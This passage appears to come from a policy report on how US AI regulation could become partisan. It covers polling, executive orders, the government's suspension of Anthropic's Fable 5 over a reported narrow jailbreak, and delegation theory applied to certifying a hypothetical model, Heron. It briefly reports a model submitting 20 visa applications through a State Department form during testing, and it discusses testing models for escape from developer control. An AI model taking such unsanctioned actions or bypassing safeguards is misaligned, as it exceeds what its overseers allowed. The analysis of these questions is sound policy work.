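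Wording can change the partisan gap as much as sampling error does. Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* describes an AIPI report, also on 1,007 likely voters, in which 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans said that AI needs regulatory guardrails, a gap of only 5 points. In AIPI's *New Polling*, 81% of voters in states with competitive Senate races preferred guardrails and 6% preferred no regulation. "Guardrails" is a mild word and "no regulation" an extreme alternative, so these figures are weak evidence of whether people would let an agency hold back Heron. But Fox News isn't promoting AI regulation as AIPI is, and its question about priorities produced a gap of 6 points.

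In the Annenberg survey, majorities of both parties said that the government had done too little, but the parties were still 24 points apart (77% to 53%), twice the gap that AIPI found. ScienceBlog nevertheless says that the partisan gap on AI regulation "shrinks to almost nothing". A designer has to look at both the majority in each party and the gap between the parties.

The partisan gap also depends on the policy. The University of Maryland found that 77% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans favoured working for a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons. But in the Fox News poll, about six in ten Democrats wanted the US to coordinate AI rules with other countries, while about six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone, a gap of roughly 20 points. Tying Heron's certificate to an international body would risk creating a similar gap in support for the certificate.

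Some evidence suggests that left and right want similar AI regulation when nobody mentions a party. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed 14,239 people in seven countries, 2,012 of them Americans, pairs of invented regulatory proposals. The proposals varied at random in whether they favoured safety or innovation, government or company control, and national or international rules. Left–right ideology did not affect which designs people preferred, or whether they thought AI needed regulation at all. However, the estimate for general support pools all seven countries, so a split among Americans might not show up in it.

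### Concern about AI

Pew's earlier surveys suggest that the one-point gap between the parties in 2025 arose because concern was rising among Democrats and falling among Republicans. The share of Democrats more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025. The Republican share fell from about 59% in 2023, when it was about 13 points above the Democratic share, to about 50% in 2025. If both trends continued after June 2025, Democrats are now clearly more concerned than Republicans.

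Other research also links views on AI to party. *Support for AI Development* (2024), which tracks opinion through repeated surveys, found Republicans more supportive of AI development than Democrats from December 2024, the month after their party won the presidency and both chambers of Congress. Its author suggests that people may be more favourable to a powerful new technology when their own party governs. PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* describes separate research in which party affiliation tended to predict people's views on regulating AI.

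### Trust in the regulator

In 2024, under President Biden, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, under President Trump, this had changed to 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats. The gap between the parties swung by 29 points, from Republicans being 16 points more distrustful to Democrats being 13 points more distrustful.

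Most of the change may have come quickly. In a Pew survey of 3,605 adults in March 2025, two months after Trump's inauguration, Anderson and Bishop found that 54% of Republicans trusted the US to regulate AI, compared with 36% of Democrats. By contrast, 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so, compared with a third of Republicans. Some of this could be ordinary disagreement over policy, since policy changed along with the president and Democrats who wanted binding rules had a reason to lose confidence. But the size and speed of the reversal suggest that many people were responding to who was in charge.

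Questions that name a politician tend to produce wider partisan gaps. *What voters want on AI from Trump* (2024) reports a poll in which 5% of Biden voters and 3% of Trump voters wanted to eliminate AI regulations entirely, but the gap was 20 points on repealing the Biden administration's AI order. When Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat Trump defeated in 2024, would have handled AI regulation better than he had, the gap was 65 points. That was still the smallest gap on any issue in that part of the survey, and 24% thought the two would have done about the same, compared with 7% on immigration.

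For Heron's certifier, this is the most worrying of the four measures. Voters who see the certifier as part of the administration are likely to judge it as they judge the president, which would make them harder to persuade with a test result.

### Views of the companies

The Axios Harris Poll 100 ranks well-known companies each year and gives each one a reputation score. According to Axios, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. These are points on a reputation scale, not percentages of people, so OpenAI's 12 is not directly comparable to AIPI's 12. Pew's question about AI companies in general does use percentages, and its gap also grew from 1 to 12.

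Anthropic's gap was only 1 point in 2026, even though the company had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Perhaps few people had heard of the quarrel, or it did not matter much to those who had. People might still react differently to the same certificate depending on which company made the model. A pollster could check by naming OpenAI as Heron's developer in one version of a questionnaire and Anthropic in another.

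### Politicians and donors

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a budget bill of a 10-year moratorium on state laws regulating AI. Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* reports that the provision would have cut off states that passed such laws from $500 million in federal funding, and that 17 Republican governors publicly opposed it. The vote doesn't prove that AI is not a party issue, though it is often cited as proof. A senator could have voted to remove the moratorium out of support for strict AI rules or out of a belief that states should make their own laws, and a senator with either view could still support or oppose federal review of Heron.

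The Republican Party remained divided afterwards. Politico's *Poll* (2026) reports that Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida opposed Trump's efforts to override state AI laws, and that the administration told Utah Republicans it opposed their AI safety bill. Such disputes make it harder for voters to tell which position is the Republican one.

State legislators from the two parties differ less on whether to regulate AI than on how. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 legislators from 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022. 65% wanted to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference between the parties. But 67% of Democrats preferred formal government regulation to softer oversight, compared with only 38% of Republicans. These figures are rough because only about 2% of the legislators invited replied. *Local US officials' views on the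 impacts and governance of AI* (2025), based on surveys from 2022 and 2023, also found Republican officials less supportive of rules to ensure that AI systems are safe, robust and fair. Requiring a licence to release Heron would be formal regulation, which is what divided the legislators.

Campaign money has gone to both parties, though unevenly. Leading the Future, a political funding network that wants light federal rules, spent at least $54 million on the 2026 midterms, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Public First, which wants stricter rules and has Anthropic's backing, spent more than $63 million. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Leading the Future has separate Republican and Democratic arms and that Public First supported candidates from both parties. Their most expensive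 clash was in a Democratic primary in Manhattan, where Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law, and Public First spent $15 million trying to elect him.

The industry's richest donors leaned more clearly to one side. In *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $50 million, mainly to Republican campaigns. A Democrat who knew this might distrust a Republican administration's approval of an OpenAI model even if the testing was flawless.

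### The November 2026 midterms

In the 2026 midterms, Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and took the Senate 56–44. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, attributes the wins partly to anger over data centres, but polls differ on how much AI mattered. More than half of the voters in NBC's exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports that Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, found AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%. The two results are compatible if Buchanan's respondents had to choose one main reason, since many people can call AI important while few put it ahead of prices or immigration.

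Local votes seem clearer, because opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 ballot contests. *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and they ranged from outright bans to zoning rules. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* found that most people who opposed a data centre in their community voted Democratic, but most Republicans opposed one too. None of these voters had to say whether a government body should approve AI models.

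The AI funding groups' results depend on which races one counts. Forty-one of the 48 candidates whom Leading the Future supported won, but many ran in safe seats. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the side with crypto and AI money lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the next morning. Democrats may conclude that attacking AI companies wins elections. Miller and colleagues quote Representative Greg Casar, who said his party's new House majority must make protecting Americans from "AI billionaires" a top priority. If other leaders take up that message, the election will have divided the parties over AI more than voters' own opinions had.

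### Experiments with party labels

In the best test, researchers would describe the same approval scheme to everyone, tell some people that Democrats support it and others that Republicans do, and compare the answers. No published experiment appears to have done this for the approval of AI models, though a few have come close.

Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which has campaigned against federal attempts to override state AI laws. Each person read about a Democratic or Republican candidate who took one of three positions on AI, and said whether that position made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Trump voters and Harris voters both favoured candidates who would make AI companies liable for harm to children. Republicans nationally were fairly neutral on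 limiting state regulation, but those in Michigan and Louisiana strongly opposed it. The experiment tests whether a policy helps a candidate, not whether a party's support changes people's opinion of the policy.

In another experiment, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. The chatbot was 28% less persuasive when a short warning said it was biased against the participant's party. A certifier might also become less persuasive if one party's leaders accused it of bias, though nobody has tested that.

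*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence against the more pessimistic predictions. Some of the study's 11,418 participants in the US, Germany and Italy received political narratives about AI and jobs. The narratives moved policy preferences in the expected directions but made people less willing to sign petitions, especially extreme ones. Political argument about AI may therefore discourage people from taking part as well as divide them into camps.

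### Why wide support does not protect an issue

Polls conducted before party leaders take sides mostly measure what people think when they have no party position to follow. Suppose a Republican president attacked the review of Heron, and a quarter of the Republicans who now support such reviews changed their minds. Republican support would fall from 64% to 48%, and the gap between the parties would grow from 12 points to 28. If Republicans are about a third of voters, total support would drop only from 68% to about 63%. Journalists could still report that most Americans want AI models reviewed, even though the parties had split over the issue.

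People do abandon positions they already hold. Kashner and Stalinski (2024), in *Preempting polarization*, cite a study that followed New Zealand voters and found that some turned against the position they had supported after a referendum on the country's flag became a party matter. Researchers still dispute how far leaders cause such changes. According to *Explaining Partisan Polarization in Vaccine Attitudes* (2026), they have not settled whether American opinion on vaccines split because people followed their leaders or because each party's supporters process information differently.

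Kashner and Stalinski's own experiment suggests that people judge a policy differently if they learn the parties' positions before weighing the arguments. They recruited 851 Republicans and taught them about net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. Everyone watched videos with arguments for and against the rule, wrote down which they found convincing, and learned that Democrats supported it and Republicans opposed it. The only difference was whether they learned the parties' positions before or after weighing the arguments. Participants then divided a 50-cent bonus between themselves and a charity that campaigns for net neutrality. Those who weighed the arguments first gave the charity 21.6% of the bonus, compared with 14.7% for those who learned the positions first. The order also affected their opinions, and that effect was still present about a month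 later.

The order made no difference to donations in a repeat of the study with 841 Democrats, whose party already favoured the rule. The stakes were also tiny, and few voters will watch balanced videos about model testing. Still, the result favours explaining Heron's review to the public before party leaders take positions on it.

### Warning signs

Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can turn AI policy into a party matter: how politicians define the problem, which policy tool they choose, who takes part in the debate, and which existing policy field the issue lands in. Combined with the polls, their cases suggest some signs that a designer could track:

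- The gap on an unchanged question about pre-release review grows. With 1,000 people from each party in each of two polls, a change of about 6 points would exceed sampling error, before any allowance for weighting. A pollster without a stake in the result should repeat AIPI's question, because 12 points is the only baseline for it so far.
- The gap widens when half the questionnaires name the president, a party or the developer.
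- Sponsors from one party drop off the main bills. If the FRONTIER Act goes ahead without its Republican co-author, that would be an early case.
- The argument moves to a subject on which the parties already disagree. In 2019 Illinois legislators from both parties agreed that employers must tell job applicants when AI reviews their video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans voted against making employers report applicants' race.
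- Neutral experts disappear from the hearings. In 2021 no academics testified on Colorado's bill about AI in insurance, and it passed on a party-line vote. The next year academics were the largest group of witnesses on a facial recognition bill, and more Republicans supported it.
- The AI funding groups stop spending in one of the parties.

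## Relying on executive action: approvals that change with the president

Trust in the government as a regulator of AI changed more than anything else the polls measured when the presidency changed hands. Executive action ties an approval directly to that trust. A president can set up a testing scheme, force a model off the market and let it back on without a vote in Congress, and the next president can undo the arrangement just as easily. The United States has tried several versions of this approach under two presidents since October 2023, and the second president changed his approach within 18 months of taking office.

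### From the 2023 order to the 2026 order

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and it can use only powers that the Constitution or existing law provides. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation, to make developers of the largest models report their safety test results to the government. Developers did not need permission to release a model. Soon afterwards the Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute, which tested models that companies submitted voluntarily.

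The order became a partisan issue within a year. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal it, and Republican and Democratic voters disagreed about repeal. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the reporting requirement. The law firm Ropes & Gray describes the revocation as the first in a series of actions aimed mostly at deregulation and exports.

The institute survived, but in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety". Its main goal was still to assess advanced models for cybersecurity and biosecurity risks before wide adoption, according to Value the Markets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns*. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release (AI Law Wiki, 2026). It became CAISSI after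 Trump's September order on the term "super intelligence", which did not require changes to existing regulations, contracts or grants (ExecutiveGov, *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*). The voluntary testing therefore continued after the change of president, but the compulsory reporting ended.

Trump's White House became more interested in testing in the spring of 2026. In April Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos Preview model because it could find and exploit flaws in software. NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that such models alarmed some federal officials and led the White House to reverse course. Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) reports that the White House drafted an order and invited AI executives to Washington, then abruptly postponed the signing. Tech Jack Solutions'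 *No Gate, Just Sharing* dates the withdrawal to 21 May and mentions lobbying calls by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. The White House had not confirmed the calls, so they are weak evidence of why it withdrew the draft.

Trump signed the order 12 days later, on 2 June. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the text nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on 22 May. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, identifies two differences. The signed order would give the government up to 30 days with a model instead of up to 90, and would require the lead agencies to consult the Commerce Secretary. Some industry officials had been able to ask for 14 days, while the public learned of the proposed time limit from a leak.

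### What the June order does

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), requires agencies to develop a classified benchmark for how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the NSA then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Heron's evaluators would test for two other dangers, biological weapons and escape from the developer's control, which the benchmark does not cover.

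If Heron counted as covered, its developer could give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government would choose these partners together, and they would get early access partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. All of this is voluntary. Under section 3(c), the order creates no licensing requirement, and under section 5(c), nobody can go to court to enforce it.

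The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that a developer might not know in advance whether its model would be covered, because the criteria are secret. The public would not have the chance to comment that it usually has when federal agencies set standards. The firm also warns that voluntary schemes tend to become less voluntary over time, as companies that stay out come under informal pressure to join.

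Section 3(c) offers a developer less protection than it appears to. It limits how officials may read one section of the order, while section 5(a) preserves every power that agencies already have by law. Those powers include export control, which the government used against an AI model ten days later.

### How the government stopped Fable 5 and let it return

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and the company's own staff had together already spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, a method that bypasses the safeguards for a wide range of tasks. US law did not provide for a formal verdict after the government's tests.

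At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a directive to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, including the company's own foreign employees. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* stresses that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Willison (2026) describes his script that queried Fable about once a minute and stopped getting answers at 9:59 pm, four hours and 38 minutes after the directive arrived.

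Export controls fit the problem badly. The government's stated worry was that someone could get around Fable's guardrails, and an American criminal could do that as easily as a foreign one. If Anthropic had been able to sort users by nationality, it could have complied and kept selling Fable to every American. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls on AI and tells companies to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. A developer that added such checks would make export controls less effective next time.

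The models came back in stages. In the week of 22 June, the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5, which is less restricted than Fable, to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls, and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide. The company promised to give federal authorities its frontier models before release. It also said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is.

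### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

The administration cited national security, fearing that hostile actors could jailbreak the models. There was a reasonable argument for acting fast. Fable and Mythos have the same underlying capabilities, and Anthropic itself had kept the earlier Mythos Preview from the general public. If only guardrails separated the public version from the restricted one, a reliable way around them would have given anyone those capabilities. Giving details in a letter might have helped the method spread, and officials may have had intelligence that they could not share. If they had waited until they were certain, an attack, on a hospital for example, might have happened first.

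Anthropic disputed the facts. It had received only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, which essentially meant asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without any bypass.

The company also objected to the standard that the directive implied. It doubted that any developer could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt almost all new releases across the industry. It aimed instead to make jailbreaks either narrow or very hard to find, and to monitor use to shut down attacks quickly. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair,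 clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Anthropic had a great deal of money at stake, and its own account is the main source for what the government told it. Its comparison with GPT-5.5 also doesn't show why the technique found only minor flaws. The technique may have been unable to unlock anything more, or whoever tried it may not have asked for anything harder. An evaluator could find out by using the same bypass on tasks that Mythos 5 can do and GPT-5.5 cannot. If Fable completed them, that would justify the government's fear, while failure would mean the directive had taken away a popular product for very little gain in safety.

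The two sides had already fallen out over Anthropic's safeguards against surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Defense Department had designated the company a "supply-chain risk" earlier in 2026. Bove also cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

This history gives people a reason to suspect retaliation, but it is only circumstantial evidence. Bove treats the quarrel and the suspension as parts of one turbulent relationship and does not claim that the quarrel caused the suspension. The refused request fits either explanation, because officials who sincerely thought the model dangerous would probably have asked the company to withdraw it before forcing the issue, and officials with a grudge might have done the same. Voters are likely to judge the motive by what they already think of the president, so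 a technical decision about one model could turn into a dispute between parties.

### No standard, no findings and no appeal

No published rule specified how well a model had to resist jailbreaks, so Anthropic could not have tested Fable for compliance before the launch. Heron's developer would have the same problem. It could spend months strengthening its filters and still not know whether one narrow bypass would get the model taken off the market.

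The letter that stopped Fable gave no specific details of the security concern, and Lutnick's post on Fable's return named no safety standard. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the government worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the models came back. The government may have allowed them back because the safeguards had improved, because it was promised early access to future models, or because it had reconsidered the original evidence. The next company to receive such a directive would need to know which of these reasons was decisive.

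Anthropic had no independent body to turn to, so it negotiated with the government that had restricted it. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorizes most of the Commerce Department's export controls, exempts decisions made under it from the usual court review of agency action. Anthropic's later draft bill would instead require a judge's order first.

Without a common standard, outsiders cannot tell whether the government treats companies equally. Forlini notes that the government worked closely with OpenAI before the launch of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and that Google gave the government early access to a cybersecurity model the same month. Neither case involved a sudden shutdown after release. Those models may have been safer, the government may have learned from the Fable episode to raise its concerns earlier, or it may have favoured the two companies.

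### The August framework

The June order gave the administration 60 days to write a framework for voluntary testing, which could have supplied some of what was missing. A White House official said the framework was complete by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order had called for agencies to design it "with AI developers", but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a briefing on 4 August. The administration then decided to share the text only with participating companies (Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

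Most of what outsiders know about the review process comes from unnamed people who attended or heard about briefings on it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the process covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. The process excludes open models, which anyone can download and run. During a review, the developer would have to keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who used the model. Officials from across the administration would take part with no single office in charge, so if they cleared a model, it would be hard to say whose decision it was.

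Keeping the test questions secret is sensible, because a published set of cyberattack tests would let developers train their models to pass and might give attackers ideas. These risks don't justify hiding the definition of a covered model or the name of the official who decides.

Criticism came from more than one political side. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, and Londoño (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, also criticised the secrecy. Other concerns were commercial. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) relays the concern that the government may be quietly deciding which companies get a head start. The Next Web argues that secret thresholds and a 30-day preview together create a gate that companies cannot publicly challenge, even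 though the scheme is voluntary.

### The accord and the new task force

On 29 September Trump met AI executives at the White House, and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord. It provides for internal and external reviews of their work, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) describes it as a commitment to self-police, which Trump called "morally binding". Nobody can enforce it in court. More than a month later, the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies, the Associated Press reported in La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The signatories promised in December to hire external auditors, which will at least let outsiders check whether they kept one part of the accord.

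Five days after the accord, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton is a lawyer and former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission with no background in technology. The other members include the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office, and the Defense Department's chief technology officer. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and the federal government's role, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. If the 120 days run from the announcement, the report would be due in early February 2027.

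Trump wants the force to keep America ahead in AI, and Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". Clayton's argument is serious, since a delay at home would not stop a rival abroad. But a force with that mission would struggle to persuade a sceptic that it had cleared Heron because the model was safe.

On 9 October the force announced a duty to report and fix security incidents, after Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a State Department web form during testing. The administration told the press that reporting was mandatory for all AI companies, but Aydogan (2026) points out in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that it did not specify penalties or a means of enforcement. Ten days earlier, the administration had relied on a voluntary accord. Developers trying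 to plan ahead had to work out how binding the press statement was.

CAISSI also moved closer to the president. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report of 12 October that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to the director of science and technology policy and the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both directors to help manage CAISSI. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. A testing unit is of little use if decision-makers ignore it, but the move gives people who distrust the president a reason to distrust the test results. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a science-policy group, told the Associated Press that she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in such institutions.

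### The case for executive action

The executive's clearest advantage is speed. The directive took effect within five hours. Trump's June order came about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, while Congress had still not passed any mandatory safeguards by early December. If the suspension was a mistake, the government corrected it in 18 days by clearing Fable, whereas a mistake in a statute could take years to correct.

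The executive also has access to classified information. The NSA can test a model against software flaws unknown to the public and compare the results with what it knows of foreign hackers' abilities. Legislators debating in public could not do this, and a civilian certifier would need security clearances and the agency's cooperation.

Another argument for relying on executive action is that an elected president has a better claim than a panel of specialists to decide how much risk the country will accept, and voters know whom to blame if the decision is wrong.

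That claim is weaker when voters cannot see the decision. Voters had no published findings on Fable to judge, and the framework is still secret. A presidential election also settles hundreds of issues at once, and a president in his second term cannot run again. A deeper problem is that the more clearly an approval belongs to the president, the more likely people are to judge it by their opinion of him. Such an approval would probably suffer the same reversal of trust that Pew's surveys found after the last change of president.

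These advantages matter most in an emergency, when harm may be imminent, the evidence is secret and a halt can be brief. They matter much less for the ordinary approval of a model like Heron, which its developer has been planning for months. Even an expert certifier would not be fully independent of the president, since its members' job security depends on the removal power at issue in the Supreme Court case *Trump v. Slaughter*.

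A company now planning a model for 2029 cannot know which rules will apply. The next president could revoke the June order on their first day in office, as Trump did with Biden's, or keep the classified benchmark and use export controls more often. Republicans who trust the present arrangement might then see a Democrat run it. A statute can also change, but a president cannot repeal one alone.

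## Writing the statute: what legislators decide and what they delegate

Delegated certification needs at least one statute. A president cannot repeal a statute alone, but Congress has to argue over it in public, which can tie the certifier to one party before it has examined any model. The argument will also recur if the statute divides the work badly between legislators and the certifier. A vague statute leaves every verdict on Heron open to a dispute about values, while legislators must amend a highly technical one each time the technology changes.

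### Which questions belong to whom

Legislators should decide how much risk the public has to bear, which models the law covers, and what happens to a model that fails. These are value judgements that testing cannot settle, and the public can vote out legislators but not evaluators. Experts should choose the tests and judge each model's results. If Congress wrote DualChem's questions into a statute, developers could train their models on them, and Congress would have to pass another law to replace the questions.

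The two kinds of question overlap. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists make a value judgement whenever they decide they have enough evidence, because the amount they need depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose Heron's evaluators run 100 independent escape tests and the model never gets out. A model that escapes 3% of the time would still pass all 100 tests about one time in 20, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. To rule out an escape rate of one in a thousand with the same confidence, the evaluators would need about 3,000 runs without an escape. Legislators can specify the tolerated escape rate and the required confidence in the statute. If they don't, the evaluators will settle part of the value question when they decide to stop testing.

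Legislators can also be too exact. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, however small the dose. Chemists then learned to detect smaller traces, so the ban came to cover negligible risks. In 1996 Congress exempted pesticide residues from the ban and required only a "reasonable certainty" of no harm. A law that demanded zero risk from Heron would probably have the same problem, because evaluators can always find some way to make a model misbehave.

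### The basic model of delegation

In *Delegating Powers* (1999), the political scientists David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran give a simple way to work out when a legislature gains by delegating. They treat the choice much like a firm's choice between making a part and buying it.

Suppose legislators want a certain level of remaining risk from AI, and call that level zero. The actual level, x, depends on the rule they choose, p, and on something they cannot observe, ω, such as how capable the next models will be:

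x = p + ω.

The legislators' loss is x², so large misses are much worse for them than small ones. If ω, which they don't know, averages zero and has a standard deviation of 0.5, legislators acting alone do best by setting p at zero. Their expected loss is then the variance of ω, 0.5² = 0.25.

An expert agency can find out ω before it chooses the rule, but its preferred level of risk differs from the legislators' by b. It will set p = b − ω, so the result will be exactly b. If b is 0.3, the legislators' loss from delegating is 0.3² = 0.09, and they should delegate. If polarisation doubles the agency's bias to 0.6, the loss rises to 0.36, and they do better by setting the rule themselves without knowing ω. The two options are equally good when the bias equals the standard deviation of ω, 0.5.

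The units are arbitrary, but the model has two implications for AI. First, an agency that leans one way under a Republican president and the other way under a Democrat does harm even if it is neutral on average. If its bias alternates between 0.6 and −0.6, legislators lose 0.36 every year. Second, the tests must be good enough to justify delegating. If testing removes only a share q of the variance, the loss from delegating becomes b² + (1 − q) × 0.25, where b is the agency's bias. With a bias of 0.3, legislators gain from delegating only if q is above 0.36. The science of testing AI models is young, and evaluators may learn too little from their tests to make up for even a moderate bias.

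Epstein and O'Halloran tested their theory on more than 250 major American laws passed between 1947 and 1992. When the opposing party held the presidency, Congress gave the executive less discretion and relied more on bodies outside the president's direct control. From January 2027 a Democratic Congress will face a Republican president, so their results suggest that its AI bills will give the Commerce Department less discretion than the bills of summer 2026 did.

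### Controlling the agency and binding the future

Legislators can reduce an agency's bias without deciding its cases. Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued in articles of 1987 and 1989 that legislators can do much of this through administrative procedure. The coalition behind a law gives its supporters a lasting advantage by setting whom the agency must consult, what it must publish, who can sue and who bears the burden of proof. The agency then tends to reach decisions that the coalition would like, even on questions that nobody foresaw. The evidence is mixed. Steven Balla tested the idea in 1998 on a reform of Medicare's payments to doctors and found little sign that the comment process favoured the doctors whom Congress had meant to help.

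Giandomenico Majone, a scholar of European regulation, described a different reason to delegate. Legislators may know enough to decide well but doubt that they, or their successors, will keep to the decision. A Congress might sincerely promise in 2027 to hold back dangerous models, then face a finished model from a popular American company while a Chinese rival is a month behind. Delegating to a body that is not tempted to approve the model makes the promise credible. On this view, some distance between the agency and the politicians is useful, whereas in the basic model it is only a drawback.

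The same numbers show how the two arguments fit together. Suppose the legislators who write a law expect to lose power to a majority whose preferred level of risk is 0.6 away from theirs.

| Who decides | Calculation | Cost to the law's authors |
|---|---|---|
| The authors, without experts | 0.5² | 0.25 |
| An agency with a bias of 0.3 | 0.3² | 0.09 |
| An agency that polarisation has pushed to 0.6 | 0.6² | 0.36 |
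| The next majority, without experts | 0.6² + 0.5² | 0.61 |

An agency that stays at 0.3 through the change of power protects the legislators who wrote the statute from the outcome in the last row. An agency that follows the president may produce the outcome in the third row. Polarisation therefore weakens the case for delegating to an agency that the president steers and strengthens the case for an independent one. It also gives legislators a reason to set the tolerated level of risk themselves, because a hostile appointee would have the most room to depart from their wishes on that question.

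### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

The best-known federal proposals of 2026 are two stages of one project. On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. In an accompanying op-ed, quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), they wrote that AI policy "can only be built to last if it’s written by both parties."

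The draft ran to 269 pages and also dealt with research funding, school curricula and workforce programmes. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), it might have gone to eight House committees as a single bill, so the sponsors split it up. Eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July. The rules for frontier models went to the Energy and Commerce Committee as the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, describes the act as part of the same framework. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republicans and three Democrats as the act's original sponsors.

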